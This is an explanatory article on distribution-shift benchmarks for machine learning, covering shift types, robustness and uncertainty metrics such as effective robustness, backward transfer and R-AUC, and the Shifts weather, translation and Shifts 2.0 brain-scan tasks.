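# Distribution-shift benchmarks for deployed machine-learning systems: Shifts, WILDS and continual-learning tests for driving

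## What distribution shift is and how a benchmark tests for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. The difference may be a new city, season, hospital or style of writing, and it often makes the model's predictions worse. A distribution-shift benchmark measures how much worse they get, using a public dataset with a fixed division into parts and a fixed scoring method. Two well-known examples use real-world data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets that range from tissue slides to satellite images. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides data for weather prediction, translation and self-driving cars, much of it from services of the Russian technology company Yandex.

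### The assumption and how it fails

Each example pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with the right answer y, such as "there is a pedestrian". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing. Developers usually assume that every example, in training and in use, is drawn independently from the same P(x, y). If that holds, they can fairly estimate how a model will perform in use by testing it on examples held out from training. Malinin and colleagues note that this assumption is widespread in machine learning but seldom holds once a model is in use.

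Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector on daytime images, tests it on other daytime images and finds that it is right 95% of the time. When a car using the detector drives at night, brightness and contrast change, and the detector may miss people it would have found at noon. The 95% estimate was correct for daytime, and more daytime testing would not have exposed the problem. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the same day-to-night example and another of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ.

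Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of P(x, y) changes. This joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(x) × P(y given x) or as P(y) × P(x given y).

- **Covariate shift** changes P(x), the mix of inputs, and leaves P(y given x) alone. Night driving is an example: the images look different, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
- **Label shift** changes P(y), the frequency of the answers, and leaves P(x given y) alone. A detector might move from a suburb where one image in fifty contains a cyclist to a city centre where one in five does. The cyclists look the same, but a model that learned to expect few of them will miss too many.
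- **Concept shift** changes P(y given x), so that the same input now has a different answer. Most American cities let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, and New York City generally does not. A model that predicts where a waiting car will go next needs different answers for the same scene in the two places.

Researchers use these terms differently. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) count the arrival of a new class as concept shift (a fox shown to a model trained only on dogs and cats), while Hodge and colleagues use a new class to illustrate label shift. Field data also rarely fit one type. The imported car encounters unfamiliar roads, a different mix of vehicles and different traffic rules at once.

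### The parts of a benchmark

In a static benchmark, the model stays fixed during the test. The developer trains it on the training data, tunes it on development data, and then scores it on two test sets. The in-domain set contains new examples that match the training conditions, and the shifted set contains examples that differ from those conditions in a known way. The drop is the difference between the two scores. All users of the benchmark divide the data in the same way, which Malinin and colleagues call a canonical partition, so that their results are comparable.

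The known difference between the training and test data is usually their domains. A domain is a set of data that share one condition, such as one hospital, city or season. Koh and colleagues treat the training and test data as mixtures of domains in different proportions. A test domain may be absent from the training data, like a new hospital, or present but rare, like online comments that mention a particular minority group.

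A change of domain does not always lower performance. Koh and colleagues tested a day-to-night shift on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, with a model that identified which of nine kinds of object were in each image. It scored 87.1% on the in-domain mix of day and night, and 89.7% on images from outside daytime alone. The shift was mild, because about half of the training images were also from outside daytime. The task also matters. Earlier studies of detection and segmentation found worse results at night, and Koh and colleagues suggest that noticing tail lights in the dark is easier than drawing an accurate box around the car.

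### Why the drop alone can mislead

A model may score lower on shifted data because that data is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, every model will do worse there, even one trained there, and the drop in score will overstate the effect of the shift. They therefore keep the test images fixed and vary the training data. A model trained only on the original fields scored 49.6%, against 63.3% for one whose training data included some of the test regions. Difficulty cannot explain that gap, since both models were tested on the same regions. This comparison requires labelled examples from the test domains, and many datasets are too small to provide enough of them.

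A weak model can also look robust if it is judged only by how much its performance drops. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The first model has the smaller drop but is still slightly less accurate on the shifted data. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from vehicle prediction, using a naive predictor that had no map and no information about other road users. On scenes with many irrelevant road users, its error in the final position rose by 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres. The error of Wayformer, a much stronger model, rose by 21%, from 2.4 to 2.9 metres. Ranking the two by percentage increase in error would put the naive predictor first, though its error on the shifted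 scenes was more than four times as large.

Taori and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective robustness. They plot the shifted score of many ordinary models against their standard score, fit a trend, and count only what a model achieves above it:

effective robustness = shifted score − shifted score expected from the standard score

If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on the shifted one, a model that scores 80% and 75% has an effective robustness of +5 points. If those that score 90% usually score 79%, a model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −3. Effective robustness compares a model with others of the same standard accuracy because models that do better on the standard test often lose less accuracy on the shifted one anyway. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) re-created the test set of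 ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

Even a fair measure of the drop leaves its cause open. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, take a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on West Virginia, it is right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. Their method finds the kinds of people common to both states and uses them as a bridge, which splits the rise in error into three parts that add up exactly:

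| Source of the loss | What it would mean in Maryland | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but hard cases | More people of the kinds the model already found difficult | Give those people more weight in training |
| Changed relation between x and y | Similar people have different chances of a job | Collect new labels or add new variables |
| Rare or unseen cases | Groups that hardly occur in West Virginia | Survey those groups |

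Cai and colleagues concede that the line between familiar hard cases and unseen ones is somewhat arbitrary. The changed relation matters most when choosing a remedy, because more data from West Virginia may not help with it.

### Where shifted data come from

The easiest way to make a shifted test is to degrade existing data. ImageNet-C, the best-known example, adds noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of strength. Such synthetic shifts are precise and isolate one change at a time, but success on them predicts little about performance in deployment. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

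Synthetic shifts can also go out of date. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that images scraped from the web already include plenty of noise and blur, so these corruptions no longer count as a shift for models trained on such images. Whether a test set is shifted depends as much on the training set as on the test set. They instead use stranger distortions, such as images rebuilt as mosaics of other images. These are new to the models, but less like anything a camera is likely to record.

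A designer can also re-split field data by sorting an existing dataset by some property and holding out one end of it. Navarro and colleagues hold out the 15% of driving scenes with the most irrelevant road users. Because all the scenes come from the same source, their format and quality stay the same and the chosen property is the main thing that varies. But a re-split cannot test for conditions missing from the original recordings, such as snow if nobody drove in it.

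Data collected under new conditions come closest to deployment, but they are the hardest to interpret because many things change at once. When researchers re-created the ImageNet test set, they tried to match the original procedure, but accuracy still fell. Re-tuning the models did not explain the fall, and the researchers could only conjecture that small differences in how people had labelled the images caused it.

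None of these methods can show that a model is robust in general. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that no model can generalise to test data that are nothing like its training data, and that even solvable shifts are hard to handle all at once. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found that results on two shifted test sets, adjusted for in-domain performance, could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

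### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

If no model can be robust to everything, it is useful for a model to signal when it is likely to be wrong, so that a car can, for example, hand control to a person. Researchers usually distinguish two sources of doubt. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself: a car approaching a fork may go left or right, and a thousand more recordings of the fork will not settle which. Knowledge uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, as when a model from a warm city meets its first snowplough. (The technical literature calls them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.)

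An ensemble estimates both. It consists of several separately trained models whose predictions the user averages. The models tend to agree on inputs near the training data and to diverge on inputs far from it, where little data constrains them. Averaging also improves accuracy because, as Malinin and colleagues explain, each model picks up different accidental patterns, which partly cancel out.

*Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) gives the standard calculation for an ensemble of models. Total uncertainty is the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the members' averaged prediction. Data uncertainty is the average entropy of their individual predictions, and knowledge uncertainty is the difference between the two. Suppose two models estimate the chance that a car will turn left. If both give 50%, total uncertainty and data uncertainty are both 1 bit, so knowledge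 uncertainty is zero. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and total uncertainty is still 1 bit. But each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so knowledge uncertainty, which reflects their disagreement, is 0.92 bits.

The distinction between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that extra measurements can reduce data uncertainty, as seeing the turn signal would in the example of the fork. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some knowledge uncertainty remains no matter how much data of the kind met in deployment is collected, but disappears after a single observation of another kind. For benchmarks, the practical test is whether high uncertainty goes with large errors. Shifts measures this with retention curves, which show how the error changes as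 true answers replace the most uncertain predictions.

### Models that change after training

Developers usually update a model after deploying it. Continual learning means training a model on a sequence of data whose conditions change, without starting from scratch each time. Its characteristic failure is forgetting, in which training on later data worsens performance on earlier data. A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier data into later training.

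Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use, based only on the unlabelled data coming in. At dusk, for example, a vision system might recompute the averages it uses to normalise brightness. This needs no annotators, but without right answers to check against, an adjustment can make the model worse.

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer (BWT), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined. After each of T tasks they test the model on all the tasks. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j just after the model has learned task i. Then

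BWT = [(R(T, 1) − R(1, 1)) + … + (R(T, T−1) − R(T−1, T−1))] / (T − 1)

Each bracket compares a task's score at the end of the sequence with its score when the model had just learned it. The last task drops out, since nothing comes after it. Suppose a detector learns day, night and snow driving in that order, with these accuracies:

| After learning | Day | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | – | – |
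| Night | 80% | 85% | – |
| Snow | 72% | 81% | 88% |

The day-driving score has fallen by 18 points and the night-driving score by 4, so backward transfer (BWT) = (−18 − 4) / 2 = −11 points. A positive value would mean that later training had improved scores on earlier tasks.

Replay can greatly improve this number. On CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports a BWT of −46 points for plain further training and −4 with replay from a store of 500 examples, when the model is told which task each image belongs to. Without that information, the figures are −96 and −45, so a great deal of forgetting remains even with replay.

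BWT has the same weakness as the drop in a static benchmark, because a model that never learned much has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested a separate small network for each task on rotated handwritten digits. The networks could not overwrite one another, so their BWT was zero, but their average accuracy was 56%. Their own method, which blocks updates that would raise the error on stored examples, reached 86%.

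The starting point of the comparison also matters, because BWT measures change only from the score just after training on a task. Suppose the detector in the table was already in service and scored 89% at night. If training on night data lowered that to 85% and it later fell to 81%, BWT would count only the second drop. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, found this pattern in a driving planner that they updated in stages and then let drive in simulation. On average, the loss relative to the original planner was already present just after the planner learned each group of scenes, and BWT showed no detectable change.

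## Shifts: weather forecasts and translation from working services

Researchers at Yandex built Shifts in 2021 with colleagues from Oxford, Cambridge and other institutions to test a model's accuracy and its uncertainty together. Malinin and colleagues presented it that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The weather task uses data from Yandex's forecasting service, and the translation task uses English sentences that professional translators put into Russian. A third task, predicting the paths of vehicles around a self-driving car, uses recordings from Yandex's fleet.

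Malinin and colleagues built Shifts because most earlier work on robustness and uncertainty used small tabular or image-classification datasets. Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* warns that promising results on small image datasets with synthetic shifts often fail to carry over to large industrial applications such as self-driving cars.

### Be right or signal doubt

Researchers had also mostly tested robustness and uncertainty separately. They measured robustness by how much a model's score dropped from in-domain to shifted data, and often judged uncertainty estimates by how well they distinguished the two sets. But a model may forecast an unfamiliar region accurately, in which case high uncertainty is a false alarm. It may also get a familiar region badly wrong because the training data contained few days with similar weather. People who act on a forecast need to know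 whether it is likely to be wrong, whether or not the data are shifted.

Malinin and colleagues therefore treat robustness and uncertainty as equally important. A model should predict correctly, and when it can't, its uncertainty estimate should be high so that a person can step in.

Developers also get no advance information about how conditions will change. The data include labels such as climate type, but only for analysing the results, not for building the model. Malinin and colleagues chose this rule because nobody can collect data for every situation that a deployed system will meet. The rule excludes robustness methods that use domain labels to learn what stays the same across domains. WILDS, by contrast, lets methods train on these labels.

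In practice the rule is a little looser, because developers receive a labelled development set that contains shifted data. They may not train on it, but they can use it to compare several models and keep the one that performs best. The weather task partly guards against this, because its final evaluation data are shifted further and include polar stations, which the development data lack.

### Retention curves

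Malinin and colleagues use error-retention curves to score accuracy and uncertainty together. They sort a model's predictions from most to least uncertain, then replace them in that order with the true answers, one at a time. Each replacement reduces that prediction's error to zero, and they recompute the mean error over the whole dataset after each one. The curve plots the mean error against the share of predictions that are still the model's own. R-AUC is the area under this curve, and lower values are better.

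Suppose a model makes four temperature forecasts with squared errors of 1, 1, 4 and 10. The mean squared error is 4. If the model is most uncertain about its worst forecast, the first replacement removes the error of 10 and lowers the mean to (1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 1.5. If it is most uncertain about one of its best forecasts, the first replacement removes an error of only 1 and lowers the mean to 3.75.

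| Forecasts kept | Mean squared error, correct ranking | Mean squared error, backwards ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 of 4 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| **R-AUC** | **1.06** | **2.94** |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the two areas. The forecasts are equally accurate in both cases, so the areas differ only because of the uncertainty estimates. A random ranking would on average give a straight line from 4 down to 0, with an area of 2. More generally, uninformative uncertainty estimates give an R-AUC of about half the mean error, which is a useful baseline for judging published results.

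A model can lower its R-AUC by making better predictions or by ranking them better, so a less accurate model can get the better score. *Shifts 2.0* (2022), which describes the dataset's later extension, illustrates this with a less robust system that has the better R-AUC because its uncertainty is more informative. In the example above, a second model whose four squared errors were all 3 would have a lower mean error, but its R-AUC would be 1.5 however it ranked them. The model with a mean error of 4 and a correct ranking would have a lower R-AUC. Preferring that model makes sense if someone can check the doubtful forecasts, but not for a service that has to publish all of them.

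The curve also assumes that a person can supply a perfect answer on request. A professional translator can come close, but nobody can know tomorrow's temperature in advance. On the weather task, R-AUC is therefore better understood as a test of ranking than as a model of how people would use the system.

Malinin and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. If most errors are about the same size, the order of replacement hardly matters and R-AUC mainly reflects accuracy. In regression tasks such as temperature forecasting, the curve mostly reflects measurement noise once few predictions remain. They therefore add a second curve based on whether each prediction is acceptable. A temperature forecast is acceptable if it is within one degree, because most people cannot feel a smaller difference.

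The F1-retention curve shows how well uncertainty picks out the acceptable predictions. At each step the model keeps its least uncertain predictions. Precision is the share of kept predictions that are acceptable, and recall is the share of all acceptable predictions that the model has kept. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, two of the four forecasts are acceptable. When half of the forecasts are kept, the correct ranking retains exactly those two, so F1 reaches 1, while the backwards ranking retains only the two bad ones, so F1 is 0. The area under the curve, called F1-AUC, is 0.70 for the correct ranking and 0.18 for the backwards one, where higher is better. Malinin and colleagues also report F1 with 95% of predictions kept, since they want a usable system to reject no more than 5% of its inputs.

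### Objections to the scores

F1-AUC can favour the less accurate of two good models. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) calculate the highest F1-AUC a model can reach at each level of accuracy if it ranks its uncertainty perfectly. This maximum rises until about 56% of predictions are correct, then falls. By their formula, it is 0.71 for a model that is right 56% of the time and 0.61 for one that is always right. The model that is always right scores lower because withholding any of its predictions lowers recall, and the area includes all the points where it withholds some.

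Traub and colleagues think better of the error-retention curve, which matches the curve they recommend. A common alternative averages the error over only the predictions that remain, and this gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. When predictions are simply right or wrong, they show that the area has a neat form. Let a be the model's accuracy, and let q be the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Then

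R-AUC = ½(1 − a)² + a(1 − a)(1 − q)

The first term is the loss that would remain with a perfect ranking, and the second is the loss that ranking mistakes add. R-AUC always improves if a or q improves and the other stays the same.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) raise a newer objection in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They ask whether a metric ranks models by how useful they are for later decisions. In one of their cases, a user can either rely on a forecast and take a penalty equal to its squared error, or decline it and take a fixed penalty. The user should rely on the forecast whenever its stated variance (the squared error the model expects) is no more than the fixed penalty.

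In the earlier example of four forecasts, if each declined forecast adds a loss of 5 and the model predicts variances of 1, 1, 4 and 10, the user declines only the last forecast and loses 1 + 1 + 4 + 5 = 11 in total. If the model instead overstates every variance a hundredfold, the user declines all four and loses 20. R-AUC is still 1.06 because the order of the forecasts has not changed.

Schneider and colleagues prove that no weighting of possible costs makes R-AUC rank models exactly by their value in such decisions. They prove the same for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, and for picking the best few items from a long list. Under their strict standard, a metric fails if it can ever put two models in the wrong order. The proof does not show how often that happens with real models on Shifts, but it means that a better R-AUC is weak evidence that a forecaster would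 be more useful to someone with particular costs.

### The weather task

The weather task uses existing forecasts to predict what a weather station then measured, so a good model learns when and how those forecasts are wrong. The target is either the air temperature two metres above the ground or one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation. Each row describes one place at one time, and its 123 features come largely from three physical weather models, one American, one Canadian and one that Yandex ran on its own servers. The features include predicted temperatures at heights from the ground to about 20 km, along with wind, humidity, cloud and pressure.

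The full dataset has 10 million rows from about 8,000 stations, covering September 2018 to September 2019. Malinin and colleagues chose weather partly because large medical and financial tables are hard to obtain. They argue, but do not test, that weather data pose similar problems because they drift over time and under-represent some groups (here, thinly populated climates).

The canonical partition divides the rows by climate and date, and uses fewer than half of them:

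| Part | Rows | Climates | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,129,592 | Tropical, dry, mild temperate | September 2018 to 8 April 2019 |
| In-domain development | 50,000 | Same as training | Same as training |
| In-domain evaluation | 561,105 | Same as training | Same as training |
| Shifted development | 50,000 | Snow | 8 July to 1 September 2019 |
| Shifted evaluation | 576,626 | Snow, polar | 14 May to 8 July 2019 |

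Most of the training data come from the northern winter and the shifted data from the northern summer. The shifted stations are in colder climates, but the temperatures they recorded were higher on average.

For a baseline, Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten models with CatBoost, an open-source library that builds long sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They measured temperature error mainly by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large misses. On the evaluation data, the ensemble did much worse after the shift:

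| Measure | In-domain | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature RMSE | 1.52 °C | 2.37 °C |
| Mean absolute temperature error | 1.11 °C | 1.75 °C |
| Precipitation accuracy | 68.2% | 46.7% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the commonest class | 37.9% | 30.0% |

The last row shows that accuracy fell partly because of the test data. The most common class makes up a smaller share of the shifted set, so always guessing that class is correct less often. But the ensemble's lead over guessing also shrank, from 30 points to 17.

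Combining models improved the uncertainty estimates far more than it improved the forecasts. A single CatBoost model had an RMSE of 2.16 °C on the full evaluation set, which is a mean squared error of about 4.67. Uninformative uncertainty would give an R-AUC of about half that, 2.33. The single model's R-AUC was 2.32, so its stated uncertainty was practically useless for finding its worst forecasts. The ensemble reduced the mean squared error by 14%, to 4.00, and R-AUC by 42%, to 1.335. A single FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, did much better than the single CatBoost model, with an R-AUC of 1.386.

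The ensemble's gain was smaller on precipitation. Its accuracy over the whole evaluation set was 57.3% and its R-AUC was 0.164. With these values, Traub and colleagues' formula gives a q of about 70%, against 67% for a single model. This means that when one of the ensemble's predictions is right and another is wrong, the wrong one has the higher uncertainty about 70% of the time. The best possible F1-AUC stops rising at an accuracy close to the ensemble's, so a small gain in accuracy would hardly change it.

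### Which uncertainty to use

Malinin and colleagues tested how well the ensemble's total uncertainty and its knowledge uncertainty (the disagreement between its members) could identify forecasts with large errors and distinguish shifted data from in-domain data. They scored the second task by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted example has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen in-domain one. Random guessing would score 50%.

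| CatBoost ensemble, evaluation data | Total uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature: detecting shifted data (ROC-AUC) | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| Temperature: finding errors (F1-AUC) | 52.4% | 50.4% |
| Precipitation: detecting shifted data (ROC-AUC) | 66.2% | 83.7% |
| Precipitation: finding errors (F1-AUC) | 58.2% | 56.9% |

Knowledge uncertainty was best at detecting shifted data, and total uncertainty was best at finding errors. This makes sense because a forecast can be off by several degrees even in a familiar climate if the temperature swings from hour to hour. A developer should therefore use knowledge uncertainty to check whether a system is receiving unfamiliar data, and total uncertainty to catch individual bad forecasts.

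The gap between knowledge uncertainty and total uncertainty in detecting shifted data depends on the type of model, though. With an ensemble of FT-Transformers, the best measure of knowledge uncertainty scored 68.8% at detecting shifted temperature data, only slightly above the 65.0% for total uncertainty.

### Climate or season?

The canonical partition changes climate and season together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes to the drop in performance. Malinin and colleagues partly separated the two effects by keeping the shifted evaluation data fixed and adding rows to the training data, much as Koh and colleagues did with wheat images. One run added data from other climates, so that only the season was new at test time. Another added data from other dates, so that only the climate was new. A third run added both.

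| Training data | What is still new at test time | Shifted RMSE | Shifted precipitation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Climate and season | 2.37 °C | 46.7% |
| With other climates | Season | 2.26 °C | 50.4% |
| With other dates | Climate | 2.16 °C | 50.2% |
| With both | Labelled "No shift" | 2.04 °C | 53.0% |

For temperature, adding other dates helped about twice as much as adding other climates. For precipitation, the two helped about equally. The runs had different amounts of training data, so this is only a rough guide to which change matters more.

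The "No shift" label is overstated, because even the last run had no training examples of summer in a snow or polar climate. The climate rows come from the original dates, and the date rows come from the original climates. The run's error on the shifted data was half a degree higher than its in-domain error of 1.54 °C. The missing combination may explain the gap, or cold places in summer may be harder to forecast. A model trained on the same kind of summer data could help distinguish these explanations, but Malinin and colleagues do not report one.

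### The translation task

Translation services often receive text that is very different from their training data. To reproduce this, Malinin and colleagues use a standard public training set of 62 million English–Russian sentence pairs, mostly formal text from news and parliaments. The in-domain evaluation set has 3,000 sentences from the news site Global Voices. The shifted evaluation set has 3,063 sentences from Reddit comments, with slang, profanity, missing punctuation and emojis.

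Reddit comments come without Russian translations, so Yandex had to make them. Editors first corrected the spelling, grammar and punctuation of each English sentence while keeping its informal tone, and professional translators then put the corrected version into Russian. The model being tested receives the uncorrected English, so it has to translate the intended meaning and gets no credit for reproducing a typing error in Russian.

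Yandex's staff also flagged each Reddit sentence for any of seven features: unusual punctuation, spelling, capitalisation, fluency, slang, emojis, or tags such as usernames and bits of code. Researchers can use the flags to see which kinds of text go with bad translations, but not to isolate the effect of any one feature, since a sentence can have several.

The baseline was an ensemble of three Transformers, the standard neural network for translation, trained from scratch on the 62 million pairs. Malinin and colleagues scored it with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ensemble scored 30.1 on news and 21.5 on Reddit. A single model scored 29.5 and 21.0, so averaging three models recovered little of the drop from news to Reddit.

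BLEU scores on different texts are hard to compare. The Reddit sentences are shorter, averaging 16 words against 25, and casual remarks can have many good translations that share few words with the reference translation. Malinin and colleagues did not train a model on Reddit text for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 8.5-point gap comes from unfamiliar language and how much from a harder test.

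BLEU is also unreliable for single sentences, and a retention curve requires a score for each sentence. The translation task therefore uses GLEU, a similar score that works sentence by sentence. The model produces several translations of each sentence, with a confidence value for each, and the error is 100 minus the confidence-weighted average of their GLEU scores.

By this measure the ensemble scored 30.9 on news and 23.6 on Reddit. If it had always chosen the best of the translations it generated, it would have scored 36.8 and 29.9. That gain of about six points on each set is nearly as large as the 7.3-point drop from news to Reddit.

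The translation R-AUC shows the weakness that Malinin and colleagues warned of. The ensemble's mean error over the whole evaluation set was 72.8, so uninformative uncertainty would score about 36.4. The ensemble scored 34.6, only 5% better, compared with 33% better on temperature. Even a good translation seldom matches the human one closely, so almost every sentence has a large error by this measure, and the order in which sentences are replaced has little effect on the score. The same uncertainty estimates distinguished Reddit from news fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 80%.

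### The 2021 challenge

The organisers ran a public competition on all three tasks, including the vehicle one. According to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, teams could build models from 20 July 2021 using the training and development data. They received the evaluation inputs without the answers on 17 October and had until 7 November to submit. First prize in each track was $5,000. Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge* reports that 50 participants from 13 countries took part in the development phase, and 17 teams and individuals went on to the final phase.

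Nobody won the translation track, because no entry beat the organisers' benchmark. This is weak evidence that the problem was hard, since Yandex Research does not report how many teams tried, and the computing required may have deterred some. The translation baselines took about two days to train on eight data-centre graphics processors, whereas an ordinary laptop could train each of the weather models in under eight hours.

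The weather track was more active, with 73 submitted methods. Ivan Bondarenko of Novosibirsk State University and Huawei won it, and three versions of the winning method took the top three places on the leaderboard. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) describes an ensemble of 20 neural networks, each with 18 hidden layers. Networks this deep are hard to train on tables because the training signal can fade as it passes back through the layers. Bondarenko therefore used self-normalising networks, which keep the values passing between layers on a steady scale.

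Each network predicts a mean temperature and a spread around it, as the CatBoost baseline does. It also learns an easier task, grouping examples by broad temperature band after the twelfth layer, and the remaining six layers refine this into an exact forecast. The full method had an R-AUC of 1.141, against 1.335 for the CatBoost ensemble, which came 55th. On the development data its retention curve was lower at every point, including where the model keeps all its predictions, so the forecasts had improved as well as their ranking by uncertainty.

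Bondarenko's explanation is that decision trees cannot extrapolate. A tree sorts each input into one of a fixed set of boxes and returns a value learned from the training examples in that box. An input far beyond the training range falls into an outermost box and gets the value learned there, whereas a neural network can continue a trend. Bondarenko demonstrates this on a small artificial dataset.

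Malinin and colleagues' own results fit the explanation. Their ensemble of FT-Transformers was about as accurate as the CatBoost ensemble on in-domain data, with an RMSE of 1.51 °C against 1.52 °C. It was clearly better on shifted data, with 2.24 °C against 2.37 °C. Combining the two ensembles gave an R-AUC of 1.151. The winning method improved on that by less than 1%, so its special design may matter less than using neural networks.

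The organisers also invited proposals for other ways to score the tasks. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) introduced alternative metrics for the temperature task, but R-AUC remained the main score in the weather competition.

### Later results

The translation baselines are now only of historical interest, because they come from a generation of models trained from scratch on a single language pair, and later models handle messy text far better. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, added typing errors to clean sentences and measured how quickly translations got worse. They estimated how many points a model would lose on COMET, a learned score of translation quality, if every word contained an error.

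| English to French, adjacent letters swapped | COMET on clean text | Estimated loss with an error in every word |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS (one language pair) | 87.7 | 71.0 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 88.1 | 21.8 |
| Tower (language model, 7 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 |

The four models were almost equally good on clean text, so a test on clean text alone would not have shown the difference. Peters and Martins also found that language models were more robust on real social-media text. None of the openly available models they tested used any technique aimed at robustness, and the cause of the improvement is unclear. Size and number of languages do not explain it, since the same errors affected two multilingual models of similar size very differently.

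The typing-error tests paired English with German, French, Korean and Portuguese, so they give no new score for the Shifts task. But the Shifts baseline is the same kind of model as OPUS, and even GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. A current model was probably trained on a lot of informal English, so Reddit comments would hardly be shifted data for it. Its training data may even include the test, because the organisers released the reference translations at the end of November 2021.

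The weather data have aged better, because the canonical partition still produces a large drop in performance. But the CatBoost ensemble is no longer a meaningful baseline, since most of the 2021 entries beat it. A new method should at least match the competition's winning R-AUC of about 1.14.

In *Wild-Tab*, Kolesnikov (2023) used the same partition to test methods that the Shifts rule excludes because they train on domain labels. Nine of these methods were compared with ordinary training, all using a simple neural network. They included Group DRO, which concentrates training on the domain where the model currently performs worst, and CORAL, which trains the network to represent all domains in statistically similar ways. With ordinary training, the mean absolute error rose from 1.353 °C on in-domain data to 1.741 °C on shifted data. The best of the nine methods reached 1.734 °C on shifted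 data, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Kolesnikov's network is another weaker model that looks robust if judged only by how much its error grew under the shift. Its error rose by 29%, against 58% for the 2021 CatBoost ensemble, but it started from a higher in-domain error, 1.35 °C against 1.11 °C. On the shifted data the two were almost equally accurate, with errors of 1.74 °C for the network and 1.75 °C for the ensemble.

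## Shifts 2.0: brain scans and a cargo ship

In 2022 the Shifts team added a medical task and a shipping task in *Shifts 2.0*. In the medical task, a model learns to find brain lesions from only 33 labelled scans, whereas the original weather task had three million training rows. In the shipping task, a model predicts the engine power of a cargo ship, and a physics model supplies the labels for conditions the ship never sailed in. Both tasks keep the original rules. The data has a canonical partition, models get no advance information about the shift, and R-AUC scores accuracy and uncertainty jointly.

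This time the team kept the final shifted test data private. Researchers submit a working model to a server, which runs it on the hidden data, so the answers cannot end up in a later model's training data.

### Six sources of brain scans

Multiple sclerosis damages the insulation around nerve fibres and leaves lesions in the brain's white matter. Doctors track these lesions on MRI scans, but marking them by hand is slow, and experts often disagree about them. The model has to label every voxel (here a cube one millimetre across) as lesion or not.

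| Site | Scanner and magnet strength | Annotators | Training scans | In-domain development / evaluation | Shifted scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | Siemens, 3 tesla | 7 | 8 | 2 / 5 | – |
| Bordeaux | GE, 3 tesla | 7 | 5 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Lyon | Siemens, 1.5 tesla; Philips, 3 tesla | 7 | 10 | 2 / 17 | – |
| "Best" | Philips, 3 tesla | 2 | 10 | 2 / 9 | – |
| Ljubljana | Siemens, 3 tesla | 3 | – | – | 25 (development) |
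| Lausanne | Siemens, 3 tesla | 2 | – | – | 74 (evaluation) |

The scanners also produce raw images of differing sharpness, and each site gave its annotators its own guidelines. Most sites use the annotators' consensus as the reference annotation, but "Best" uses that of the more experienced of its two annotators, according to Hugging Face's *Shifts 2022*, a copy of the openly licensed scans.

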